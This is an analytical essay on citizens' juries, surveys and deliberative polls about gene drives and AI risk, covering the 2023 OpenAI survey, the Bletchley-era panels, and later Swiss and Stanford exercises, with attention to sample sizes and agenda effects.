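Kaebnick, in *Does Gene Editing in the Wild Require Broad Public Deliberation?*, calls broad deliberation highly desirable but rejects a moratorium that would last until it has taken place. Nobody has agreed on what would count as successful deliberation, so a rule that required it could become an indefinite ban. People would also die during the delay, since malaria kills hundreds of thousands a year. Kaebnick proposes that developers proceed openly and in stages, with chances to stop, while broad panels work out general principles and local communities still have a say on individual releases.

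Kaebnick also warns that the first approved release will set a precedent, after which people will argue about how to use the technology rather than whether to. If so, under a soft requirement, the broad panel may meet only after others have decided whether to use it. Staged trials help only if the early stages are reversible, and Kuzma points out that with some designs, a single escaped animal could spread the gene through an entire population.

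### Are 25 people too few?

James Fishkin, the inventor of the deliberative poll, objects to small juries. In *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, he argues that a panel on gene drives should show what the public would think under good conditions for considering the issue. A citizens' jury of about 25 people cannot do this, because it is too small to check statistically whether it resembled the public at the start or whether its changes of opinion were more than chance. Fishkin also worries that jury members go along with the group to reach a verdict, whereas participants in a deliberative poll give their final views confidentially.

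If 15 members of a perfectly random jury of 25 supported a release, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points, so support among a similarly briefed public could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%. With 226 people, the average for a deliberative poll, the margin is about 6.5 points. Changes of mind are just as hard to interpret. If eight jurors moved towards supporting the release and two moved away, the net swing would be 24 points, but a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Real juries are less reliable still, because their members volunteer and influence one another.

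Fishkin has a stake in the larger format, but the objection does apply to some supporters' view of juries. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (2026), which puts the usual size of a jury at 25 to 35 people, says a jury's recommendations are supposed to represent what the wider public would recommend if it had the same chance to learn and deliberate.

One reply is to claim less for a jury's conclusions. *Genome Editing*, the report of a project built around an Australian citizens' jury on human genome editing (a different kind of risk), describes the jury's role as "discursive". The jury shows what happens when members of the public engage with the science under good conditions, and its conclusions are informative but not decisive.

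Small panels are quite good at revealing what worries people. If one person in ten would raise a concern, a random panel of 25 has a 93% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>25</sup>) of including at least one of them. For a concern that one in twenty would raise, the chance is still 72%. The New Zealand groups were not random or large, but they still raised rats on ships, uninsured damage and hybrids with the *kiore*, a rat that matters to Māori. A regulator would want to deal with such problems regardless of how many people had thought of them.

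No comparable panel of the general public seems to have considered gene drives using Fishkin's own method, the deliberative poll. The closest attempt he describes took place in a large class at the University of California, Berkeley, where the physicist Saul Perlmutter ran one on gene drives two years in a row. Fishkin calls the exercise exemplary except that the participants were Berkeley students, and he does not give the results.

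## The 2023 public ranking of AI risks for OpenAI

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, asked 1,000 people what it would take to make AI safe. The sample was large enough to avoid Fishkin's objection to small juries, but participants took an online wiki survey and did not deliberate. OpenAI had agreed beforehand to consider and respond to the results.

ChatGPT was then about seven months old, so the survey probably recorded many first impressions. It is still useful here because its list of statements included AI systems taking over, which people had to weigh against more familiar worries such as misinformation.

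### From votes to a priority score

The participants matched the US census on age, sex, income and region, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). Over two weeks, they compared pairs of endings to a sentence about "making AI safe for the public" and picked the one they preferred in each pair. The sentence broke off at "I want to make sure…". The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 endings, and participants added the other 44.

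Each ending received a "priority score" based on its wins and losses. The full statistical model for wiki surveys takes hours to run, so the All Our Ideas website, which hosted this one, was built around a simpler formula that Salganik and Levy describe. For a statement with *w* wins and *l* losses,

$$\text{score} = \frac{w+1}{w+l+2}\times 100$$

Suppose one statement wins 66 of its 98 contests and another wins 34 of 98. Their scores are (66 + 1)/(98 + 2) × 100 = 67 and (34 + 1)/(98 + 2) × 100 = 35. These vote counts are invented, but 67 was the top score in this survey and 35 was the score of a statement about nuclear weapons. A new statement starts at 50, and one that has won its only contest gets 67 rather than 100.

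In two earlier surveys, the results of this shortcut had a correlation of about 0.95 with those of the full model. But the shortcut treats a win over a popular statement the same as a win over an unpopular one, and someone who votes 100 times has 100 times as much influence as someone who votes once. The votes can therefore be unrepresentative of the population even when the sample of participants matches the census.

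Small differences in score also mean little. Distinguishing a score of 67 from one of 64 with 95% confidence would take about 1,900 contests per statement, or about 130 comparisons per participant. A gap as wide as 67 to 35 would be detectable after a few dozen contests.

### What came top and bottom

The table paraphrases most of the statements.

| Rank | "I want to make sure…" | Score |
|---|---|---|
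| 1 | People fully understand AI and do not rely on it too much | 67 |
| 2 | There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| 3 | Controls check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and block harmful answers | 64 |
| 4 | People use AI to help others, not to hurt them | 64 |
| 5 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and developers are transparent | 63 |
| 132 | People do not get too attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
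| 133 | The model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with | 37 |
| 134 | "AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons" | 35 |
| 135 | AI models are free to speak as they wish, as people are | 33 |
| 136 | "Get rid of regulations" and let AI run wild | 20 |

Participants had written all of the top five statements. This is weaker evidence that the public expanded an expert agenda than the Citizens Foundation, which runs the website, claims in *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). In Salganik and Levy's surveys, respondents also wrote eight of the top ten ideas for New York City and seven for the OECD, although their ideas scored lower on average than the officials' own. Respondents' ideas were more numerous and more varied, so some did very well and others very badly. In the AI survey, participants wrote fewer statements than the organisers did, so numbers cannot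 explain the result, but variety still could.

The organisers also sorted the statements into 15 categories and ranked the categories by average score. Four are about how to handle risks, and eleven name a type of risk.

| Rank | Category | About | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | Handling risks | 5 |
| 2 | Understanding | Handling risks | 5 |
| 3 | Governance | Handling risks | 32 |
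| 4 | Misuse | Type of risk | 19 |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | Type of risk | 12 |
| 6 | Advanced AI | Type of risk | 10 |
| 7 | Ecosystem (the structure of the AI industry) | Type of risk | 6 |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | Type of risk | 14 |
| 9 | Social and economic effects | Type of risk | 21 |
| 10 | Legality | Type of risk | 5 |
| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | Type of risk | 18 |
| 12 | Cognitive impact | Type of risk | 3 |
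| 13 | Wellbeing | Type of risk | 4 |
| 14 | Accessibility and who is affected | Type of risk | 9 |
| 15 | Non-interference (worries about heavy-handed rules) | Handling risks | 3 |

The counts add up to 166 rather than 136, so some statements must belong to more than one category.

"Advanced AI", which covers systems taking over or developing survival instincts, came sixth overall and third among the types of risk, ahead of the categories that include bias, jobs and privacy. That is fairly high for a danger that nobody had explained to the participants. No category measures concern about catastrophe as a whole, because other possible catastrophes are spread across the table. Biological weapons are in the misuse category, arms races are in the ecosystem category, and the oversight category includes whether people can control AI systems. Misuse also includes scams and censorship, so its average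 is a poor measure of how much people feared a biological attack.

### Why the nuclear comparison did badly

The category averages don't support the idea that people dismissed talk of extreme danger, despite the score of 35 for regulating AI like nuclear weapons. The advanced AI average covers ten statements, so one could score low while the others scored well. The nuclear statement may not be among the ten, because it is at least as much about governance as about advanced AI.

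Its wording probably explains much of its poor result. Joined to the start of the sentence, it reads "I want to make sure AI models are dangerous", which a literal-minded voter would reject. The two statements below it don't complete the sentence properly either, and the one just above it seems to have lost a "not". But voters could overlook clumsy writing, since they evidently worked out what the second-place statement meant even though it was badly garbled in the original.

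Agreeing with the nuclear statement also meant accepting that AI models are dangerous, that they need regulation, and that the regulation should resemble the rules for weapons no private citizen may own. Anyone who wanted strict rules but also wanted to keep using ChatGPT had a reason to pick the other ending. The phrase "sufficient regulations" in the second-placed statement left voters to decide how much was enough. But specific demands sometimes win. The winning statement in New York called for a ban on fracking in the area that supplies the city's drinking water, where officials would have written something vaguer about protecting the watershed. So the comparison with nuclear weapons may have put people off more than the demand for regulation did.

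The score only shows how a statement did relative to the other statements, many of which were very easy to like. A voter who fully agreed with the nuclear statement could still have preferred one about better oversight.

### Is governance a bigger concern than any one risk?

The organisers concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk, and there is some support for this. They had set out to learn which risks of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, the public wanted to measure and reduce. They wrote their own statements to suit evaluations, which are tests of how a model behaves. The top concerns were largely outside what such tests can measure, so the organisers widened their recommendations. It is also harder for 32 governance statements to average a high score than for five, because many of their contests are against each other and every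 win for one is a loss for another.

The ranking compared remedies with risks, but the two don't really compete. Someone who is terrified of AI-designed weapons may vote for oversight because it might prevent them. A general remedy guards against many dangers, so it could beat each of them in turn even if voters cared only about the dangers. The unfinished sentence "I want to make sure…" also favored remedies, since it invites people to name a safeguard. The ranking is good evidence that people wanted someone to be in charge of AI, but it is poor evidence that they worried less about takeover or misuse than about procedure.

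When moderating statements, the organisers deleted duplicates, nonsense, insults, irrelevant remarks and statements they could not act on, such as one saying that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". They kept the call to "get rid of regulations", which came last. Participants could therefore vote against deregulation, but those who opposed AI itself could at most support the strictest rules on the list, and their votes then counted as support for governance. A statement opposing all AI work might have done as badly as the nuclear one, but there is no way to know because the organisers deleted it.

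Pollsters have since asked about something close to a halt. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites polls in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place, and 57% favoured immediate federal regulation. In another poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. Priority scores are relative, so comparing them with these percentages cannot show how far opinion has moved since June 2023. The polls do suggest that an organiser who left out the option of a halt today would miss a position that most Americans hold.

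### OpenAI's response

Six participants later joined a roundtable with OpenAI. The organisers had contacted the first few people who expressed interest and checked that they were serious, so the six were keener than most. They worried particularly about relying on AI too much. One woman compared chatbots to GPS, which she thought had stopped people from learning their way around. Another participant expected governments to hand over more and more decisions to AI until people lost control of their own lives: "Maybe it is better, but it also scares me a lot." This is close to what some specialists mean by a gradual loss of control, though the participant was not sure it would be a disaster.

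Overreliance got its own finding and recommendation, based on the top statement and the roundtable, even though statements about AI's effect on people's thinking ranked twelfth of the 15 categories. The other five recommendations were to monitor models after release, show that usage rules are enforced, share data on how people use AI, explain the technology better, and create more forums for public input. None dealt specifically with takeover, although it ranked higher than AI's effect on people's thinking.

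OpenAI also sent the survey to some ChatGPT users. In its published response, it agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and pointed to work already under way, but it did not promise any specific new measure or mention the statements about advanced AI.

#### Public input after 2023

OpenAI was already inviting applications for grants to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* described such efforts as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation. Ten teams received $100,000 each. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported that many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, and that some found that people recruited online leaned towards optimism about AI. Both findings are also reasons for caution about the June ranking.

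The company then set up a "Collective Alignment" team to feed public views into its models. VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR* responded to the news with amusement. In a study described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot answers to sensitive questions. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, without checking the final wording with participants.

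In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a dataset from the same study. It contains about 15,000 criteria for good answers to questions on subjects such as universal basic income and discrimination in hiring. The 2023 survey had asked what could go wrong with AI, but by this stage OpenAI was asking the public how a chatbot should answer.

The public has less influence over decisions about catastrophic risk. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a separate Preparedness Framework covers the risks of frontier capabilities. The Model Spec also has rules against contributing to catastrophes, but these are hard rules, which no user or developer can override. OpenAI warned in 2025 that public input was less likely to change rules higher in the hierarchy. Staff approve every change to the Model Spec.

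OpenAI's stated ambition is much broader. Its *Our principles*, from April 2026, calls for key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes and "not just made by AI labs". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* found it unclear how this would work while AI labs put millions into lobbying. The policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June repeats the principle, but none of its headings is about public input. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. That subject is much closer to the 2023 statements about advanced AI than to the chatbot answers OpenAI asked people to rank in 2025.

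## Two lay panels on AI in autumn 2023

In autumn 2023, two groups spent 30 hours or more learning about AI before giving their views, whereas the people who ranked AI risks for OpenAI that June had voted without a briefing. Eleven people in England followed the British government's AI Safety Summit and the public events around it, and 40 Americans met online to judge particular uses of AI. Both groups said much more about rights, accountability and the public's role than about disasters. Perhaps people come to care most about these topics once they know more about AI, or perhaps the organisers showed them little else.

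### Eleven people and the Bletchley summit

Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Participants discussed frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time, and worried mainly that people would misuse these systems or lose control of them. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

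Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, defended the narrow agenda by saying that global discussions had produced no in-depth work solely on frontier AI. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, called the emphasis disappointing in *AI Safety Summit*. It said that many well-resourced organisations already worked on catastrophic risks, often with ties to leading technologists and AI companies. It also argued that whoever gets attention in these debates gets power.

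The AI Fringe, a separate programme of events around the Summit, aimed to widen the discussion beyond frontier AI and include communities that had historically had little voice in it. Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, convened the People's Panel on AI to follow both the Summit and the Fringe. The organisers recruited the panel's 11 members from an existing mailing list. People on such a list have already agreed to be contacted, so they were probably more willing than most to take part.

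The members came from across England and spent over 30 hours on the task. They went to Fringe events, spoke with experts, discussed their own experiences and followed news from the Summit, which was open only to invited guests. Hopkins Van Mil, the company that later ran the British dialogue on solar geoengineering, facilitated the discussions. On 3 November the members presented seven recommendations to an audience that included people from Google, Mozilla and the trade body TechUK. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists them. The members wanted:

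- a global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, and includes the global South;
- a British system of governance in which citizens and government make decisions together, using evidence from researchers, industry and civil society;
- more public awareness of AI's opportunities and of risks such as addiction to social media;
- training for people whose work changes, perhaps from a fund that employers pay into;
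- a continuing national conversation about AI, with the panel kept in being;
- a shared vision of a life in which AI serves human needs;
- openness from everyone involved, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models.

The sixth recommendation reflects how the members preferred to approach the whole subject, starting from the society they hoped for rather than the risks AI poses. A group that starts this way will naturally talk about schools and jobs. Its members may also think a catastrophe is quite likely, but they have less reason to mention it, even though any future they might hope for depends on avoiding one.

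Two of the recommendations call for a bigger role for citizens, which Connected by Data also campaigns for. The members' own argument was that the public already trusts juries of citizens with life-changing decisions. The comparison supports the idea that ordinary people can judge a difficult case. But a court also makes sure that jurors hear both sides, and a lay panel needs its organisers to do the same.

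#### What the members made of the Summit

On their last morning the members reviewed the Summit and the Fringe together. They were glad to have heard about jobs, education, elections, the creative industries, the need for regulation, and the politics of AI, including that some people don't think AI is a good idea. They also welcomed the Bletchley Declaration's recognition that AI safety matters, and comparisons with safety systems in other fields, such as nuclear technology and airlines. These differed from the comparison with nuclear weapons that had done badly in the OpenAI survey.

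They wanted to hear more about five things:

- AI and climate change;
- the power that technologists hold, and who should have power;
- the current harms of AI, particularly through social media;
- practical safety systems for AI "as a possible weapon of mass destruction";
- how to involve citizens at all levels of democracy.

The panel's members asked for more on both present harms and catastrophic risks, so anyone who cites the panel as evidence that the public cares only about present harms is ignoring the fourth item. Their complaint was also milder than AlgorithmWatch's. They wanted more attention to current harms, but the review does not say that the Summit had given too much to extreme ones. They seem to have accepted that the danger from weapons of mass destruction was worth discussing, but found the discussion short on practical measures.

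We still can't infer much from this item about how worried the members were, because it is one line on a slide, in a list with no order of priority. It also concerns weapons, which people use against other people, so it isn't evidence of what the members thought about AI systems escaping human control, the other main worry at Bletchley. None of the seven recommendations deals specifically with weapons or loss of control, although a global governing body could take on both.

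The audience responded warmly. Antony Walker, TechUK's deputy chief executive, called the panel the most important AI event of his week and said that people had not heard enough from the public, though in the remarks that Davies prints he does not commit TechUK to anything. The members got part of their wish to continue when Public Voices in AI, a British research project, later worked with the panel. The project presents the panel as an example of how to include the public, but this is well short of the place in national decision-making that the members had asked for.

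### Forty Americans and four uses of AI

The US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence took place in October 2023. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, ran it with the Center for New Democratic Processes, a non-profit whose founder, Ned Crosby, devised the American citizens' jury.

Recruitment was much more careful than in England. According to Syracuse University's *Who Gets to Govern AI?*, the team chose the 40 members from 2,000 people who had answered a survey. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview with Zhang from before the assembly, describes a plan to survey a random sample of American adults, ask for volunteers and choose the members from among them by sortition. Members would get a stipend for the 40 hours of meetings and, if they needed it, a loaned laptop, faster internet and help with childcare.

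Zhang (2024) reports in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that the members came from 21 states and from across the political spectrum. Over eight days they heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists. They considered systems built on search and browsing history, health records, images of faces, and administrative data. Brookings, which hosted the launch of the results that December, says the members discussed how to assess risks, which harms these uses might cause, and who should be responsible for them.

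The assembly's four cases were "high risk" in the sense regulators often use for AI, meaning that a mistake or an unfair decision could seriously harm someone. The European Union's AI Act, then under negotiation, applies the phrase to systems used in areas such as hiring and policing. A face recognition system can lead the police to arrest an innocent person, and a widely used one could do this to thousands, but nobody expects it to kill a large share of a country's people.

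#### What the members concluded

The members saw benefits and dangers in the same systems. They thought AI could help with diagnosis but wanted safeguards against misdiagnosis and discrimination. They saw a use for face recognition in public safety and identity checks but worried about privacy and about racial and gender discrimination.

The members also agreed that a system does serious harm if it violates people's human or civil rights, even when it is "technically correct". A perfectly accurate camera system might do such harm by identifying everyone at a protest. Zhang says this consensus formed "organically", which makes it better evidence of the members' own concerns than a vote on a proposal the organisers had written.

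Some members blamed individual users for misuse, but more wanted to hold developers and the organisations that deploy AI accountable when a system causes harm. A majority wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who was accountable in a given case. Zhang's article does not give vote counts, so the majority may have been as small as 21 of the 40.

The organisers planned to survey members before and after the assembly to see whether they had learned anything. By the end, nearly all said they knew enough to tell someone what AI is and what it does. Zhang takes this as a sign that ordinary people can learn the subject. The evidence is modest, because the article gives no matching figure from the start, and members who felt able to explain AI may not have been able to.

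#### General systems and specific ones

Syracuse University reports that the assembly judged general AI systems, including the generative AI behind chatbots, riskier than systems built for one task. A general system can do so many things that it is hard to predict how it might cause harm. This finding is closer than the others to the concerns at Bletchley.

Specialists who worry about frontier AI often begin with the same argument, then add that a system able to do many unforeseen things might help someone make a biological weapon or might pursue aims of its own. The examples in the university's account are far less extreme: bad medical advice, deepfakes, and chatbots that gain influence over lonely users. Zhang also mentions young people who harmed themselves after relying on chatbots as therapists. Most of the widely reported cases came after October 2023, so at least some of these examples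 probably reflect later events and not the assembly's discussions. Her warning in the same article that AI agents could have "disastrous consequences" is her own view, not a finding of the assembly.

The assembly's plan called for an overview of AI, including generative AI, before the members turned to particular uses. So they had some basis for comparing general systems with specific ones. But all the cases they examined in detail concerned specific uses, and they had less information about what a much more capable general system might do.

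### Two meanings of safety

The Summit mostly judged danger by what an AI model can do, while the American assembly judged it by how people use a system. These approaches can lead to opposite conclusions. If a government used an old, fairly simple program to decide who gets disability payments, and it wrongly rejected thousands of people, the assembly would count this as a serious failure. The Summit would have paid it little attention because the program is far less capable than frontier models. If a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the Summit would have treated that as an emergency, but an assessment of the model's use in search, health care, administration and face recognition might reveal no problems.

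Members of the People's Panel talked about work, addiction and who holds power, as many speakers at the Fringe did, but they also took up part of the Summit's agenda.

Both panels favoured some remedies that work mainly after something has gone wrong. The English members wanted AI companies to keep a record like an aircraft's flight recorder, which crash investigators read so that airlines can prevent the next accident. The record would protect the companies' intellectual property, but they could share it openly after a failure. The agencies and courts that the Americans preferred would assign responsibility once a system had caused harm. These remedies are sensible for harms that happen often enough for people to learn from them, but less useful against a disaster so large that there may be no second chance. Liability can still make developers more careful in advance, but it deters them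 less when the possible damage far exceeds what their company is worth, because the company could not pay for it.

We don't know whether either panel would have chosen differently if it had considered such a disaster. People who are asked about wrong diagnoses have good reason to want to be able to appeal to a court.

### Did the members put present harms first?

The argument that informed citizens put present harms first rests on how much time the panelists had. They spent far longer on AI than survey respondents do and could question specialists, yet they still concentrated on rights, jobs, accountability and their own lack of influence. Newspapers around the world had also reported the May 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. If even one American in ten would have raised extinction unprompted, a random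 group of 40 would almost certainly have included such a person.

But members of a panel mostly discuss what organisers put in front of them, and this is the more convincing explanation for the American assembly. Schmidt Sciences published three of the four subjects before the assembly met, and none of them leads naturally to a discussion of catastrophe. Zhang's summary of the expert testimony covers how AI works, the state of regulation and the four kinds of system, but does not mention extinction or loss of control. A member might have raised either one during the 40 hours of meetings without it appearing in a short article. But the assembly's task was to judge particular uses of AI, so it would be wrong to say that its members considered a catastrophe and ranked it low.

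The English case is harder to judge. The members certainly knew about catastrophic risk, because they followed the Summit all week and it was about little else. However, they attended Fringe events and only received updates from the Summit. They may have learned that governments were worried about catastrophic harm without hearing a specialist explain why or answer a sceptic. Davies does not identify anyone who argued to them that AI posed an extinction-level risk, and the line about weapons of mass destruction could have come from a speaker, the news or the members themselves.

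The discussions also drew on what organisers call lived experience. This is a good source of evidence about social media or automated decisions at work, but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so drawing on it probably favours familiar harms. Panels can still consider unfamiliar ones. None of the participants in NASA's forum had experienced an asteroid impact, yet they discussed one for hours once they had scenarios, probabilities and a list of possible responses. Although specialists cannot offer comparable probabilities for AI, organisers could provide scenarios and invite speakers who disagree about them.

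*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports a survey, run in the same month as the American assembly, that asked US voters and experts about 18 large-scale risks from advanced AI. Respondents rated how likely each risk was, from 0 to 100%, and how severe its impact would be, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The risks appeared in random order to avoid bias from their position in the list. Respondents also chose whether companies, national governments or international bodies should manage the risks.

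Those respondents did not deliberate, but assembly members could answer the same questions before and after hearing the arguments. Their answers would help show whether they thought a catastrophe unlikely or just wanted the government to deal with biased algorithms first. Neither panel in autumn 2023 collected such evidence, and some organisers have since limited their deliberations to everyday uses of AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, for example, held a national deliberation on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as work, health care and housing, and left out generative AI.

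## AI assemblies and deliberative polls in 2025 and 2026

Two years after those panels, a Swiss exercise produced better evidence of how much people fear losing control of AI. In November 2025, 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI and wrote 20 proposals. Before they met, the organisers surveyed 734 people, including the future members, and most were very worried about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. None of the assembly's proposals deals specifically with this risk.

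Most of the other AI panels in 2025 and 2026 had little chance to discuss the subject, because their organisers asked about topics such as hiring software and county services. One small group did discuss losing control of AI and pausing its development, but its members had paid to join.

### What Swiss respondents worried about

The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) covers the survey and the assembly. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people aged 16 or over, using random addresses from the Federal Statistical Office, and about one in ten replied. They suspect that the subject put off some people who felt they knew too little about AI.

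Respondents rated their concern about six possible problems. AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable ranked fourth, with 63% very or extremely concerned, just behind loss of privacy (65%) and ahead of job losses (59%). The report's executive summary gives the figures for the top three concerns and for job losses but omits uncontrollable AI.

In another question, people could choose up to two of six priorities for Switzerland's AI policy. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3% of all choices, compared with 36.4% for data protection, 21.8% for ethical guidelines and transparency, and 9.1% for preventing unemployment and supporting workers.

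Most people picked two answers, so these figures understate how many people chose each one. The summary gives 68% for data protection, which must be the share of respondents, so the average respondent made about 1.87 choices (68 ÷ 36.4). On that basis, roughly 40% of respondents (21.3 × 1.87) wanted preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI to be one of the government's top two priorities.

Both questions were worded loosely, and neither mentioned extinction or mass death. Someone might call AI uncontrollable because governments can't keep up with the companies that make it, and "dangerous AI" could include a faulty medical program. Still, a general fear of AI getting out of control was common among people who had received no briefing, and many of them wanted the state to do something about it.

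### From eight clusters to five issues

About a quarter of the respondents, 177 people, were willing to attend all four days. They were somewhat better educated than the rest and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers drew 40 members from this pool, adjusting the odds of selection so that the group would better match the population in age, sex, education and politics.

The organisers did not adjust for attitudes to AI. If the members' attitudes were similar to those of the other respondents, about 25 of the 40 were already very or extremely concerned about uncontrollable AI when they arrived. The organisers could check this because every member had answered the survey, but EPFL's report does not give the members' answers separately.

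The assembly met over two weekends. On the first day Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained the history of AI, how it works, and the data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of the national parliament discussed regulation, data security and digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it relies on. On the second day Salathé spoke again, as did Olga Baranova of CH++, a Swiss technology policy group. EPFL's account of these talks doesn't mention loss of control, though a member may have raised it during questions.

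The members then wrote their own agenda. In groups, they turned their hopes and concerns into issues an outsider could understand, presented these to the whole assembly and voted on them. This produced eight clusters of issues. Members appear to have been free to propose anything.

On the third day they argued over which five of the eight issues mattered most. They merged some and dropped one, though parts of it could still come up under the others. The five that remained were the role of the state, access and education, work, the traceability of AI output, and responsible practices.

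EPFL doesn't name the eight clusters or the one that the members dropped. Loss of control may have been the one they dropped, in which case they considered it and ranked it below the others. Or it may have gone into a broader issue, such as the role of the state, and been left out during drafting. Or perhaps nobody proposed it, or it got too few votes on the second day.

On the last day, the members wrote proposals under each issue, some for society and some for policymakers. EPFL counts 20 proposals, but the English translation lists only 19. The table compares the survey's six concerns with the closest proposals.

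| Possible problem | Very or extremely concerned | Closest proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses, such as hacking | 81% | A federal task force against cybercrime |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% | A label that proves a human made something |
| Loss of privacy | 65% | Courses on data protection for all ages |
| AI too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | None specific |
| Job losses | 59% | A tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses; money for retraining |
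| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | An independent body to audit ethical compliance |

The members also proposed a new federal office for AI. That office or the audit body could take up loss of control, but the members did not ask either to do so. Slightly fewer respondents were worried about job losses than about loss of control, yet job losses had an entire issue with four proposals.

#### "Good servant, bad master"

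The fear of losing control does appear in the preamble, which the organisers compiled from members' spontaneous remarks at the end of the assembly. Under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", the members objected to AI making decisions in their place and called for limits on how far AI systems can decide autonomously. They also thought that AI might be developing too fast for politics to keep up, and urged the authorities to act without delay, though they did not ask for a pause.

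Since the remarks were spontaneous, they are fairly good evidence that members cared about human control, but it is harder to tell what kind of control they meant. Much of the rest of the preamble is about dependence in daily life, with requests that people keep human friends, protect the young from dependency, and leave everyone free not to use AI. A "bad master" could be a system that escapes its makers or a chatbot that someone consults before every decision. The participant in OpenAI's 2023 roundtable who expected governments to hand over one decision after another to AI feared something between the two.

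One likely reason for the missing proposal is that the members had to address their proposals to Swiss society and policymakers, who can open an office or pay for courses but have little power over systems that American and Chinese companies build. This can't be the full explanation, because the members did ask for an international legal framework to protect copyright, and they could also have asked for international limits on autonomous AI.

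The briefing may also have mattered. On average, members left with a more favourable view of AI than they arrived with. They may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or the speakers may have spent more time on how to manage AI than on what could go badly wrong. These explanations can't be separated without a control group or a fuller record of the talks.

EPFL also had an interest in the outcome. One of its professors was the main expert on both briefing days, and one of the proposals calls for lasting funding for AI research at institutions including EPFL. The members still rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. Universities were already the most trusted developers of AI in the survey, with 57% of respondents reporting high trust in them and 10% in technology companies. So the members might well have wanted to fund university research regardless of who briefed them.

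### Hiring software, AI agents and county services

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, ran a deliberative poll on AI regulation. Unlike the Swiss assembly, it had control groups. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated, while 273 and 67 people, respectively, served as controls.

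The national groups were large enough that, if opinion was evenly divided, a gap of about 9 percentage points between participants and controls would be statistically significant at the 95% confidence level. In Colorado the gap would have to be about 18 points, so the poll could easily have missed a real difference between the two groups there.

The agenda limits what the results can show about catastrophic risk more than the sample sizes do. The organisers based it on Colorado's law about algorithmic decisions, so participants discussed what consumers should be entitled to and what the law should require of companies that develop or use predictive systems. The poll could therefore record changes of opinion only about how to regulate such decisions. It had no question that would have shown whether participants became more worried about superintelligence.

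Basing an agenda on a single law also risks making the results outdated. Colorado's legislature had already postponed the law by the time the participants met, and it replaced the law in 2026, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains. The participants' views on fairness in hiring may still be useful to other states, most of which have introduced bills on AI.

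A month later the same lab held a deliberative poll on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to get the user's approval before finalising an action.

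This is close to the Swiss members' wish that AI should not decide for them, but more specific. However, an approval rule mainly protects against mistakes, such as an agent paying the wrong bill. It would be less useful against an agent that was trying to avoid supervision, which is the case that worries many specialists. Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and three other companies took part in the forum. Its question was how to develop and deploy agents, which assumed that companies would go ahead. Outside academics and non-profits checked the briefing for balance, but the briefing covered answers to that question.

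#### Snohomish County

In May and June 2026 a civic assembly (an American name for a citizens' assembly) met in Snohomish County, north of Seattle. Local reporters had revealed that city officials in the area were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. The organisers asked how the county should use AI to make its services "more effective and efficient", in the words of the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*. DemocracyNext warns against this kind of question, since it comes close to assuming that the county should use AI.

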